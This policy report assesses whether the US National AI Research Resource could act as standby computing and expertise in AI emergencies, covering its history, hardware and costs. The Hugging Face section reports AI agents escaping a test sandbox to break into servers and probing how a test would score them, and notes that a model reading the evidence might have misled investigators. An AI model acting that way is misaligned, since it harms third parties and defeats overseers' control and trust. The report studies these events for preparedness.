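# The US National AI Research Resource as Standby Computing and Expertise for AI Emergencies

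## What the National AI Research Resource is and how it began

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared US pool of computing, data, AI models and support for researchers and educators. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds most academic computing research, leads NAIRR and opened it as a pilot in January 2024. Federal agencies and companies contribute machines, credits, software and staff time, and researchers at US institutions apply for a share. In September 2026 NSF began turning the pilot into a lasting service, with the San Diego Supercomputer Center leading a new operations centre.

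### The gap between universities and companies

Much current AI research needs hardware that most universities cannot afford. In *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), a plan requested by Congress, the NAIRR Task Force described computing and data as concentrated in large firms, rich universities and national laboratories. This concentration was also drawing people out of academia and into a few corporations. Private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new companies fell.

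Gil and Jha (2024), who co-chaired a workshop that NSF supported in May 2024, report in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* that a typical campus cluster has a few hundred data-centre chips for the whole university to share. The internal clusters of companies such as Google, Meta and NVIDIA have from hundreds to tens of thousands. Some academics use those machines through internships or joint projects, but cannot always publish what they find. Others choose research questions to fit the computers they already have. Graduate students often have to replace failed parts and update software on clusters that their own research groups bought.

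The people making this case stood to gain from the remedy. The workshop brought together AI researchers and specialists in research computing, and the Task Force included the head of the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which now helps to run NAIRR. But an outside study, the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, reached much the same view. It found that the number of researchers who depend on shared computing and the price of the hardware were both rising faster than public investment. The pilot has not closed the gap. When NSF announced a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs in August 2026, it still described access to AI infrastructure as "highly uneven".

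### From the 2020 Act to the pilot

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to form a task force. The task force was to investigate whether a national AI research resource was feasible and advisable, and to draw up a roadmap for one. Congress defined the resource as a system that gives researchers and students in all scientific fields access to computing, AI-ready public datasets, teaching tools and user support.

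The Task Force started work in June 2021, with its seats split equally among government, universities and private organisations. It held 11 public meetings, consulted 65 experts and delivered its final report in January 2023. It dissolved that April, 90 days after submitting the report, as the law required.

Its plan called for a federation of many providers. One federal agency would be the administrative home, a steering committee from several agencies would set the direction, and an independent operating body would run the web portal and daily operations. The computers would stay with separate providers, which would deliver computing as a service. The agencies would select and support these providers. This arrangement matters for any attempt to redirect the resource quickly, because no single owner holds all the machines.

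The NAIRR Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources themselves, in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years to keep the equipment current. The system would have an open zone for ordinary science and a secure zone for legally protected data. Academics, non-profit organisations, start-ups and small businesses could all apply if they were based in the United States or affiliated with a US organisation.

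All this required Congress to authorise the resource and appropriate the money. The Task Force therefore added a quicker option, a pilot that could start in parallel, and the White House adopted that option. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, directing NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days by combining federal and private contributions. NSF held a design meeting with agencies, academics and companies on 7 November. It launched the pilot on 24 January 2024, four days before the deadline, and called it "a first step" in a press release that insideHPC reproduced in *NSF to Launch Advanced Computing National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described it at the time as a two-year programme.

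So the pilot began with whatever its partners offered, and without the dedicated purchases that the Task Force had costed.

The resource's name has recently become inconsistent. According to Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though the technology's legal definition has not changed. In October, NSF's *Super Intelligence* page still listed the "National AI Research Resource Pilot". By November, the University of California San Diego's *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke, 2026) had spelled out NAIRR as the "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing".

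### Goals and focus areas

NAIRR has had four official goals from the start, though NSF has reworded them since the Task Force wrote its version.

| NAIRR Task Force, January 2023 | NSF, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Spur innovation | Accelerate AI and the discoveries that AI makes possible |
| Increase diversity of talent | Expand the AI workforce and train new researchers and educators |
| Improve capacity | Increase the capacity, integration and use of public and private AI resources |
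| Advance trustworthy AI | "Advance AI interpretability, security and trust" |

The fourth goal comes closest to the work an AI crisis might call for. Interpretability is the study of which internal calculations produce a model's behaviour. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one project in that field and another in security. The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University, aims to let researchers across the country examine the internal computations of large language models, using an NSF-supported cluster called DeltaAI. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting malicious code into programs that otherwise looked normal, and found that this was possible. The resource supports a broad range of research, and the same list includes a project on crop pests and another on cancer treatment.

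NSF divides the work into four focus areas:

- NAIRR for Research, which NSF leads, runs the portal and hands out access to computing and other resources.
- NAIRR Secure, under the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, explores protected environments for research on data with restricted access.
- NAIRR Data and Models, also under NSF, works on making datasets, software and models fit together across providers.
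- NAIRR Classroom, again under NSF, covers teaching, training and outreach.

Two of these had different names at the launch. Akin Gump's *NSF to Launch National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024), a law firm's note, lists the four as NAIRR Open, Secure, Software and Classroom.

### What researchers receive

A supercomputer is a large set of processors that work on one problem at the same time. The Naval Postgraduate School in California acquired one in 2026 that is small compared with the companies' clusters and is not part of NAIRR. It has 36 general-purpose processors and 72 graphics processors, according to Military Times' *Military’s largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base* (2026).

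Graphics processors, or GPUs, do most of the computing in AI. Engineers first designed them to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at the same time. They suit AI because training and running a model requires much the same kind of arithmetic.

A GPU-hour, the usual unit for allocating computing, is one GPU in use for one hour. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, pledged 100,000 GPU-hours to the pilot. The Navy school's 72 GPUs, running day and night, would take about 58 days to supply that many. The unit is rough because a new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one.

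An allocation is a grant of a stated amount of computing on a named system for a stated period. A group at Cornell University, for example, used a start-up allocation from NAIRR to train and test AI models on untying simulated knots. An allocation does not normally reserve a machine for its holder. On a shared cluster, researchers submit jobs to scheduling software, which starts each one when its turn comes and enough processors are free. Gil and Jha found that this often means significant delays on campus clusters.

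Cloud credits work like a prepaid balance with a company that rents out computing. The holder can usually choose among the company's machines and services. Microsoft contributed $20 million in credits for Azure, its cloud service.

NAIRR also gives researchers access to AI models, and what they can do with a model depends on the form of access. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model, alter it and observe its internal calculations. For example, users who accept the licence for Meta's Llama models can download their weights.

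Access through an application programming interface, or API, is narrower. The user's program sends a question over the internet to the company's computers, which run the model and return only the answer. Anthropic offered the pilot this kind of access to its Claude model for 10 researchers working on climate change. Gil and Jha point out that an API supports fewer kinds of research because users can't access the model itself. A team can test how the model behaves but can't examine its inner workings to find out why it behaves that way.

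### NAIRR and ACCESS

NSF was giving researchers time on supercomputers long before NAIRR. Its general system for this, ACCESS, replaced an earlier programme called XSEDE in 2022. Researchers in any science can apply through ACCESS to use machines that NSF has paid for at universities around the country. NAIRR is limited to AI research, AI-enabled science and teaching, but it also offers companies' cloud credits, models and software alongside the supercomputers.

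NAIRR and ACCESS share some hardware. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* lists Delta, Frontera, Bridges-2, Expanse and Anvil among the pilot's systems. All five were running before NAIRR existed, and most already served ACCESS users. Newer equipment is also shared. SambaNova (2026), a chip maker, announced in November an expansion of Sagebrush, a system in Texas for running AI models, under an NSF award whose title names both ACCESS and NAIRR as beneficiaries. Adding the two programmes' capacity together would therefore overstate how much computing the government could call on. When a NAIRR project uses time on a shared machine, researchers in other fields, such as astronomy or chemistry, would often have used that time otherwise.

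### How large it has become

Official counts of NAIRR's size differ, mostly because they were made at different times and by different organizations. At the launch in January 2024, NSF was joined by 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations. About two years later, Government Technology reported nearly 600 research projects, 14 federal agencies and 28 industry partners. In July 2026, NSF's own page listed more than 600 projects and 6,000 students, with 13 other agencies and 28 partners outside government. Adding NSF itself to those 13 agencies gives the 14 that Government Technology reported.

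On 1 September 2026, NSF gave the number of projects as over 800. The July page probably carried a figure from the spring, since some 200 projects are unlikely to have joined over the summer, and NSF had already used "more than 600" in its account of the pilot's first two years, written after a meeting in March.

These totals cover everything the pilot has supported since 2024, so fewer teams are working at any one time. The totals are also a poor guide to computing power. Gil and Jha observe that most academic AI projects need a small or medium amount, while a minority need a great deal.

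### A resource for planned research

None of NAIRR's four goals concerns emergencies, and NSF's public description of the resource includes no role in responding to one, so using it that way is only a possibility. In this report, an AI emergency is a situation in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm and the government needs technical analysis within hours to weeks. NAIRR appears to have much of what the analysts would want, including GPUs, models whose weights they could inspect, and researchers who already study how AI systems fail.

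The National AI Research Resource offers access on terms suited to planned, open research, so it may not be able to serve in an emergency. Researchers ordinarily get time on a national supercomputer by writing a competitive proposal that describes the project and its expected results. Gil and Jha's workshop found that even ordinary AI research fits this procedure badly, because the experiments are exploratory and their needs are hard to predict. An emergency would be even harder to describe in advance, and some of its material might be too dangerous to share on an open academic system.

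## What an AI emergency demands and who supplies it now

Writing on AI emergencies has mostly dealt with plans and legal powers. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive national security threats relating to AI. It examines how the US government would cope with three hypothetical crises: an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of it, a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Its ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, auditors placed inside AI companies, a dedicated response unit, plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills.

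Wasil and colleagues present these scenarios as plausible, not certain, and an emergency could be much less extreme. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) might be damaging a hospital's network, and officials would need to know quickly how to stop it. If they know they can end the harm by switching a system off, they would have little need for a supercomputer.

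### The analytical work

Six tasks would probably take up most of the analysts' time. Computing is the main limit on only some of them.

Testing a newly released open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is the most self-contained task. Analysts can load the weights onto their own GPUs without anyone's permission and set the model problems in, say, virology or hacking. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has costed this kind of work, points out that results depend on the scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Evaluators have to try many arrangements to find the model's best performance. They then read hundreds of pages of its output to check whether it solved a problem properly or the question was flawed. Computing power limits the speed of testing most, followed by the shortage of people who know the dangerous field. IFP expects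 other agencies, such as the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, to help with tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

To reproduce a failure, a team makes the system misbehave again under observation. The team needs the exact version of the model, the original instructions and a copy of the environment the model was working in. It also has to run the case many times, because a model's output varies between runs. When the model is private, the limit is access to it, which the company that owns the model controls.

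Logs record what an agent did and often the reasoning text it produced. The logs from one run can contain millions of words, so analysts use other AI models to read them. The developer or the victim holds the logs, so analysts are limited first by access to them. Once they have the logs, the speed of their analysis depends on how much computing power is available.

Examining a model's internals requires its weights and skills that few people have. Researchers are still developing the methods, and a team could spend a week on a model without finding the cause of its behaviour.

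Testing a fix means running the altered model on the cases that failed, on disguised versions of them, and on ordinary work. The disguised cases matter because a change can hide a fault without removing it. The available computing power limits how many cases the team can test. Once the fix has been tested, only whoever operates the model has the authority to install it, and nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

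The remaining task is modelling the effects on outside systems, such as a power grid or a payments network. Supercomputers have run conventional simulations of this kind for decades, but the data they need is scarce. It comes from the companies that run those systems, and the government may lack the power to demand it. Similar gaps appear throughout the list. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that the White House review its existing emergency powers. It suggests that officials may need new ones to obtain incident reports, issue subpoenas or get access to models.

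### How much computing one large model takes

A model runs at a useful speed only if all its weights fit in the memory of the GPUs running it. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, has about 1,000 gigabytes (GB) of weights. GPUs commonly have 80 GB each, so the team needs at least 13. Data-centre GPUs usually come eight to a machine, so in practice the team needs two machines, which have 16 GPUs and 1,280 GB in total. The spare 280 GB holds the text that the model is working on.

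Real models are already near this size. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in June 2026, has 744 billion parameters, according to the news site Forkast. Stored at one byte each, the parameters need ten GPUs, which again means two machines. Stored more precisely, at two bytes each, they need 19 GPUs, which means three machines. GLM-5.2 has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each piece of text. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the whole model still has to be loaded.

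Sixteen GPUs can run one copy of the model, which is enough to ask it questions, but testing it quickly in an emergency takes many more. One copy running for a day uses 384 GPU-hours. Suppose a full set of tests would take one copy ten days. To finish in a day, the team would need ten copies, or 160 GPUs. Trying three kinds of scaffolding at the same time would take 480. Checking a fix would mean repeating much of this testing.

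Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, needs even more hardware. Analysts might fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its safeguards and see what an attacker could get from it, or to test a repair. Standard training methods use about 16 bytes of memory per parameter because they store corrections and running averages alongside the weights. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 16,000 GB, or 200 GPUs in 25 machines, not counting the training data. Lighter methods, which freeze the model and train a small addition to it, need little more than the original 16 GPUs but may not show everything that full training would.

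These figures are of the same order as those in a proposal cited by the FAS memo, which calls for a secure government cluster of 128 to 512 GPUs to evaluate advanced models. That is enough for between 8 and 32 copies of the trillion-parameter example. Crisis analysis needs far fewer GPUs than building the models does. Meta used 16,000 to train one version of its Llama model, and xAI's Colossus cluster has 200,000. The difficulty is getting several hundred GPUs together within a day or two, on machines that other people are already using.

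### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used site for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's part only the following week, when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI said that its own security team had noticed the activity, and that Hugging Face had begun its forensic work before the two companies' teams were in contact.

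So Hugging Face, the victim, did the first analysis. Its staff used AI models to help read a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They first tried leading commercial models through APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and attack data in-house. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advised other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own hardware before an incident.

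The developer, OpenAI, then published a technical report on 26 August. In the CyberScoop article *OpenAI*, Otto (2026) says that the company traced the agents' behaviour back to May and blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They answered seven agreed questions about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 full transcripts and a large archive of messages between agents, and let them talk to nine of its researchers.

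They couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts and provided a much fuller set only on the third visit, after METR had pointed out the gaps. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the company removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that some of its drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

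Computing mattered in this investigation but never stopped it. OpenAI gave the team free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR estimates that the team spent about $400,000 of credit. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. A token is a short piece of text, usually less than a word. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. METR called the increase "very helpful". Computing limits came up once more, when OpenAI said that it couldn't recover the exact time of every agent action within its time and computing constraints.

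An outside group would have struggled to match that supply. If one GPU could process 10,000 tokens a second, which is optimistic for a large model, processing 400 million a minute would take about 670 GPUs. That is more than the government evaluation cluster in the FAS memo would have, even at its largest. The 400 million figure was a ceiling that the team may seldom have reached, but it suggests that reading logs quickly can take more hardware than testing a model.

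The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, to read most of the evidence, and more computing from OpenAI couldn't fix that weakness. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. A second reading with an unrelated model would have been a useful check.

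Careful analysis changed the explanation. Early accounts described the agents as stealing an answer key, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI first treated the event as a security problem and later decided that the model's behaviour was the cause. A government deciding whether to restrict a model would need to know which explanation was correct.

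Federal agencies are almost absent from the published accounts. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the incident, and the FBI declined to comment for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). The two companies and three invited researchers produced the published technical analysis.

### The release of Mythos and GPT-5.5

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both much better than their predecessors at unaided cyberattacks. IFP describes the federal government as "largely unprepared", despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Mythos was released, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure,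 still had no access to it.

IFP tells this story to argue for more money for government testing, so it had a reason to pick the worst details. Even so, the details all concern access and coordination. A supercomputer would not have helped an agency that lacked permission to use Mythos, which was a private model.

Better testing may not have changed the government's decisions either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a later dispute in which the administration put export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model. Government evaluators seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their results apparently had little influence. Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people close to the president.

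### Whom the government would ask first

Those evaluators work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI already has the access to private American models that an emergency team would want.

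CAISI is very small, however, and its position has become less settled. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington but notes that no company or agency is legally required to heed them. The administration removed one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

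Since the start of October, the centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI is still the more familiar name. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, partly because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), officials at the centre were reporting informally to a White House office and the head of NIST was filling in as director. President Trump had also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Moving the evaluators closer to the president could help in an emergency, since their findings would reach him sooner. Critics told the Associated Press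 that the White House might also alter or mute those findings.

Unlike CAISI, the Energy Department has large computers and experience with secret work. Its 17 national laboratories lead the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump launched in November 2025 to connect federal supercomputers, data and AI systems for scientific discovery. *Federal AI Enters a ‘Storming Phase’ Under the Genesis Mission* (GovCIO Media & Research, 2026) reported in January that one laboratory alone had more than 500 separate computing environments, each with its own staff, procedures and security classifications. In April Darío Gil, who runs Genesis (and is not the Gil of the NSF workshop), still spoke of a gap in the government's AI supercomputing, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026).

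NIST, CAISI's parent agency, joined Genesis in August through its AI centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). This links the agency to the laboratories, though not obviously in the ways an emergency would need.

Most of the hardware is in commercial clouds. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, say that private owners hold almost 94 percent of US computing power. They may have little of it to spare. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* quotes Nvidia's finance chief as saying that same month that "the clouds are sold out". She was talking to investors and had reason to stress demand. "Sold out" also describes contracts, and a provider that wanted to help could delay some of its own work to free a few hundred GPUs, a tiny part of its stock. The government would need a contract ready, or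 a company willing to start without one.

Developers are the last group of suppliers. In July only OpenAI could offer the model, the logs, staff who understood them and enough computing for the outsiders it invited. But a developer also decides what outsiders see, and may be the party at fault. For now, outsiders get access only by invitation. When OpenAI reviewed its models' wider activity online, it notified dozens of organisations, some of them run by governments. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI would generally withhold names where it thought the affected parties needed protection. The Decoder describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

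### What a stronger CAISI would cost

The best-developed proposals for closing these gaps would enlarge CAISI. Their prices differ widely, mainly because they cover different things.

| Version of CAISI | Cost per year | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026, from IFP | About $15 million | Present work: a $10 million appropriation plus about half of a two-year $10 million federal loan |
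| IFP's "limited" version | $26 million | Basic evaluations, baseline standards and a clearer view of the main risks |
| IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million | Every readiness task in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, including frequent testing, work with the intelligence agencies and standards |
| FAS's "CAISI+" | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | Evaluations, safety research, emergency warnings to the president, 80 to 150 technical staff and a high-security computing centre |

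Only the FAS plan includes a formal emergency role. Its director could call urgent meetings of senior national security officials and put warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing. It is also the only plan with a large building cost, because it would house its own secure machines. The IFP estimate is mostly for people. It sets computing at 8 per cent of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million of the $84 million. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would keep a little over 200 GPUs running all year. This is enough for routine testing, but a crisis could need more.

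Congress has been considering smaller sums. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June would give CAISI $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the real need is closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require. The president's request for fiscal year 2027 is $27 million, close to IFP's limited version. In November the Associated Press still gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer had reported in July that the British budget was almost six times as large as CAISI's. The two estimates probably differ because only one counts the loan.

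By comparison, METR's team used credit worth 4 per cent of that yearly allocation in six days, on one incident.

### What would be left for NAIRR

There is a good case that responders to an AI emergency would not need NAIRR's computers. A shortage of computers did not hold up the work for long in either of the 2026 events. The obstacles were a private model, data in a company's hands, safety filters and confusion among agencies, and NAIRR has no power over any of them. None of the ten preparedness recommendations from Wasil and colleagues concerns computing. Egan and colleagues recommend shared response plans, joint exercises with companies and a review after every serious incident, but not a reserve of computers. The FAS memo does look for extra capacity, but it doesn't mention NAIRR. It turns to the Energy Department's laboratories and suggests exploring "AI-crisis-related surge computing"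 with a pilot of the National Strategic Computing Reserve, a federal plan for sharing computers in a national crisis.

This case is convincing for private models. A cooperating developer can supply better access and more computing than NAIRR could, and without the developer's cooperation NAIRR's researchers have no model to run. Anything secret would go to the Energy Department or to CAISI's classified arrangements.

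Anyone can download open-weight models, so the government needs no company's permission to study them, and many teams can easily divide the work. One group could test a model's hacking ability while another tried to remove its safeguards and a third examined its internals. CAISI has too few people to do all of this in a week, and the developer of a foreign model might not help.

Hugging Face had its own GPUs and staff who could run a large model on them. A hospital group or a state government with 17,000 lines of attack logs would probably have neither, and commercial models might block its requests too. A shared machine with a suitable open-weight model already installed would solve that problem if the organization could legally and safely send its logs there.

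The third reason to want another supplier is independence. Google and Microsoft both develop advanced models and rent out computing, so the government could have to ask a company for the computing it needs to investigate that company's own product. In July the investigators depended on the developer's model as well as its computers. If the developer released the data, university researchers could repeat such an analysis on publicly funded machines with different tools.

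All three jobs are small compared with what the companies do, and each would need between 16 and a few hundred GPUs at the start. The GPUs would have to be modern, have enough memory, be connected closely enough to run one large model, and be available within a day or two.

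## The computing and models in the pool and who controls them

NAIRR's public machines include about 1,360 GPUs of the type that very large AI models need, with about 600 in the largest group. Five university computing centres run the machines, and researchers in many fields already use them. A Texas supercomputer with 4,000 newer GPUs opened to its first users in November 2026, though NAIRR's share of it is not yet clear. Companies have also pledged cloud credits, model access and specialist hardware, but by January 2026 the cloud offers from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google were all paused.

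### The public machines

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the type and number of processors in each federally supported machine in January. The table below uses those figures but leaves out Frontera, which has since closed, and machines without AI hardware.

| Machine | Operator | Processors on NAIRR's list |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) | 608 H100 |
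| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), Illinois | 456 H100 |
| Expanse | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 H100, 208 V100 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 H100, 264 V100 |
| Anvil | Purdue University | 80 H100, 64 A100 |
| Delta | NCSA | 400 A100, 400 A40 |
| Jetstream2 | Indiana University | 360 A100 |
| Lonestar6 | TACC | 48 A100 |
| PATh | Partnership to Advance Throughput Computing | At least 32 A100 |
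| Voyager | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 336 Intel Gaudi |
| Neocortex | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 2 Cerebras CS-2 |
| AI Testbed | Argonne National Laboratory, for the Energy Department | Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq systems |

The H100, A100, A40 and V100 are NVIDIA GPUs, and the H100 is the newest and best suited to a large model. Most software for running AI models is written for NVIDIA hardware, so the Intel, Cerebras and other specialised processors would be hard to use quickly unless someone had already adapted the model to them.

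Argonne's testbed is the only Energy Department equipment on the list. Researchers who want time on the department's large supercomputers apply to its laboratories separately, under different eligibility rules.

It is harder to establish how much of each machine NAIRR can allocate. NCSA says DeltaAI has 608 GPUs, not 456. The lower number is exactly three-quarters of the higher one, so it may be NAIRR's share. Vista's figure looks like the whole machine, because TACC's director, Stanzione (2026), gives it 600 GPU nodes in *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility* (a node is one computer in a cluster). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found in 2024 that NAIRR could allocate only part of Delta and Lonestar6, but couldn't tell how much.

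The centres also add equipment without much notice. NCSA's *Delta Allocations* lists H200s for researchers, which succeeded the H100 and are not on the January list. TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) mentions 72 GPUs of the newer Blackwell type, which the centre attached to Vista to test parts for its next supercomputer.

In principle, these machines could do most of the analysis that an emergency might call for. DeltaAI's GPUs have 96 GB of memory each, so 11 could hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. Testing such a model in a day with three kinds of scaffolding took 480 GPUs in the earlier example. Vista and DeltaAI each have that many, but the test would use about four-fifths of Vista, or 24 more GPUs than the 456 that NAIRR lists for DeltaAI.

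The connections between GPUs also affect which jobs the pool can handle. Vista seems to have one GPU in each node, so a model that needs a dozen GPUs would run across a dozen nodes, and the network would have to carry data that normally stays inside one or two machines. TACC gave Vista a fast network, so this is workable, but it takes more skill to set up. Testing and log reading are easier to spread out because each copy of a model works independently, so five centres could each run some of the copies. Fully retraining a large model on GPUs in five states would be impractical.

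### Summit, Frontera and Horizon

NSF still lists time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, as the Energy Department's main contribution, but the machine no longer runs. The department had planned to switch it off after five years. It kept Summit going through 2024 because scientists still wanted it and the building had room, according to *Summit's bonus year of scientific achievement* (2024) by OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that ran the machine. OLCF then set 15 November 2024 as Summit's last day.

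This removed most of the pool's original computing power. CSET calculated that everything NAIRR offered in April 2024 was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. Summit supplied 87.5 per cent of that, and the rest of the pool was equivalent to about 625 H100s.

Frontera, a Texas machine with 360 small GPUs and thousands of ordinary processors, has gone as well. CSET credited it with another 4.5 per cent. TACC ran it on a "best effort" basis in its last months because some spare parts were no longer available, according to TACC's *The Future of Frontera and Horizon*. TACC's *User Updates* gave 15 October 2026 as the last day for submitting jobs.

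So about 400 of the 5,000 that CSET counted remain. The 1,360 H100s in the table all joined later. With some other additions, they bring the public total to perhaps 2,000, well under half of the 2024 figure. The practical loss is smaller than the drop in the total suggests, because Summit's GPUs dated from 2018 and a project had to need at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs, to use it. CSET's comparison also left out memory, which usually determines whether a large model will run at all.

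Horizon, the replacement for Frontera at TACC, has 1,000 nodes with four Blackwell GPUs each. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) lists 185 gibibytes of memory per GPU, or about 199 GB. One node could hold GLM-5.2, the 744-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face used in July, at one byte per parameter. That would leave only about 50 GB for the text the model was working on, so two nodes would be better. Two nodes would also be enough for the trillion-parameter example. The test that took 480 ordinary GPUs would need 240 of Horizon's, or 6 per cent of the machine.

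TACC rates Horizon at 20 exaflops (billion billion calculations a second) for AI work at half precision. CSET put the whole 2024 pool, including Summit, at 3.77 exaflops. The real gap is probably smaller, because chip makers often quote speeds that rely on a shortcut in the arithmetic, which CSET excluded.

Horizon wasn't ready for general use at the end of November 2026. TACC had promised the first phase for the autumn in *Horizon*, and early users got access on 17 November, but some of the storage was still missing. The early users include some of the 11 research teams whose programs TACC runs to check that the machine performs as it should. A new machine with few users is easier to clear for urgent work than a busy one, but it is also more likely to break down.

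NAIRR's access to Horizon is unsettled. In Bruch (2026), *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, Stanzione says that the facility that includes Horizon will provide the computing NAIRR users need "for discovery at scale". He gives no number of GPUs or hours.

### What the other agencies give

With Summit gone, the other federal agencies contribute mainly data, software and advice. The Department of Agriculture provides its 2022 farm census, NOAA provides weather and ocean data, and the patent office provides its own records. The National Institutes of Health provide biomedical datasets and platforms for using them. Analysts in an AI emergency would have little use for most of this.

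A few contributions would help more. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, provides open-source tools for checking autonomous systems and resisting deliberate attempts to fool a model. NIST offers expertise on testing and evaluation, and the Food and Drug Administration offers test methods it developed for medical AI. The Defense Department contributes a toolkit on responsible AI and people who help manage how computing is allocated, but none of its own supercomputers.

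### What companies pledged

NSF published the pledges in this table, and the last column gives the position in January 2026 according to Dahan and colleagues.

| Contributor | Pledge | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million of support, including $24 million of computing on its DGX Cloud | Paused |
| Microsoft | $20 million of Azure credits | Open |
| Voltage Park | One million H100 GPU-hours, with storage and staff time | Open |
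| Cerebras | Up to four exaflops of computing on its own chips, with staff time | Open |
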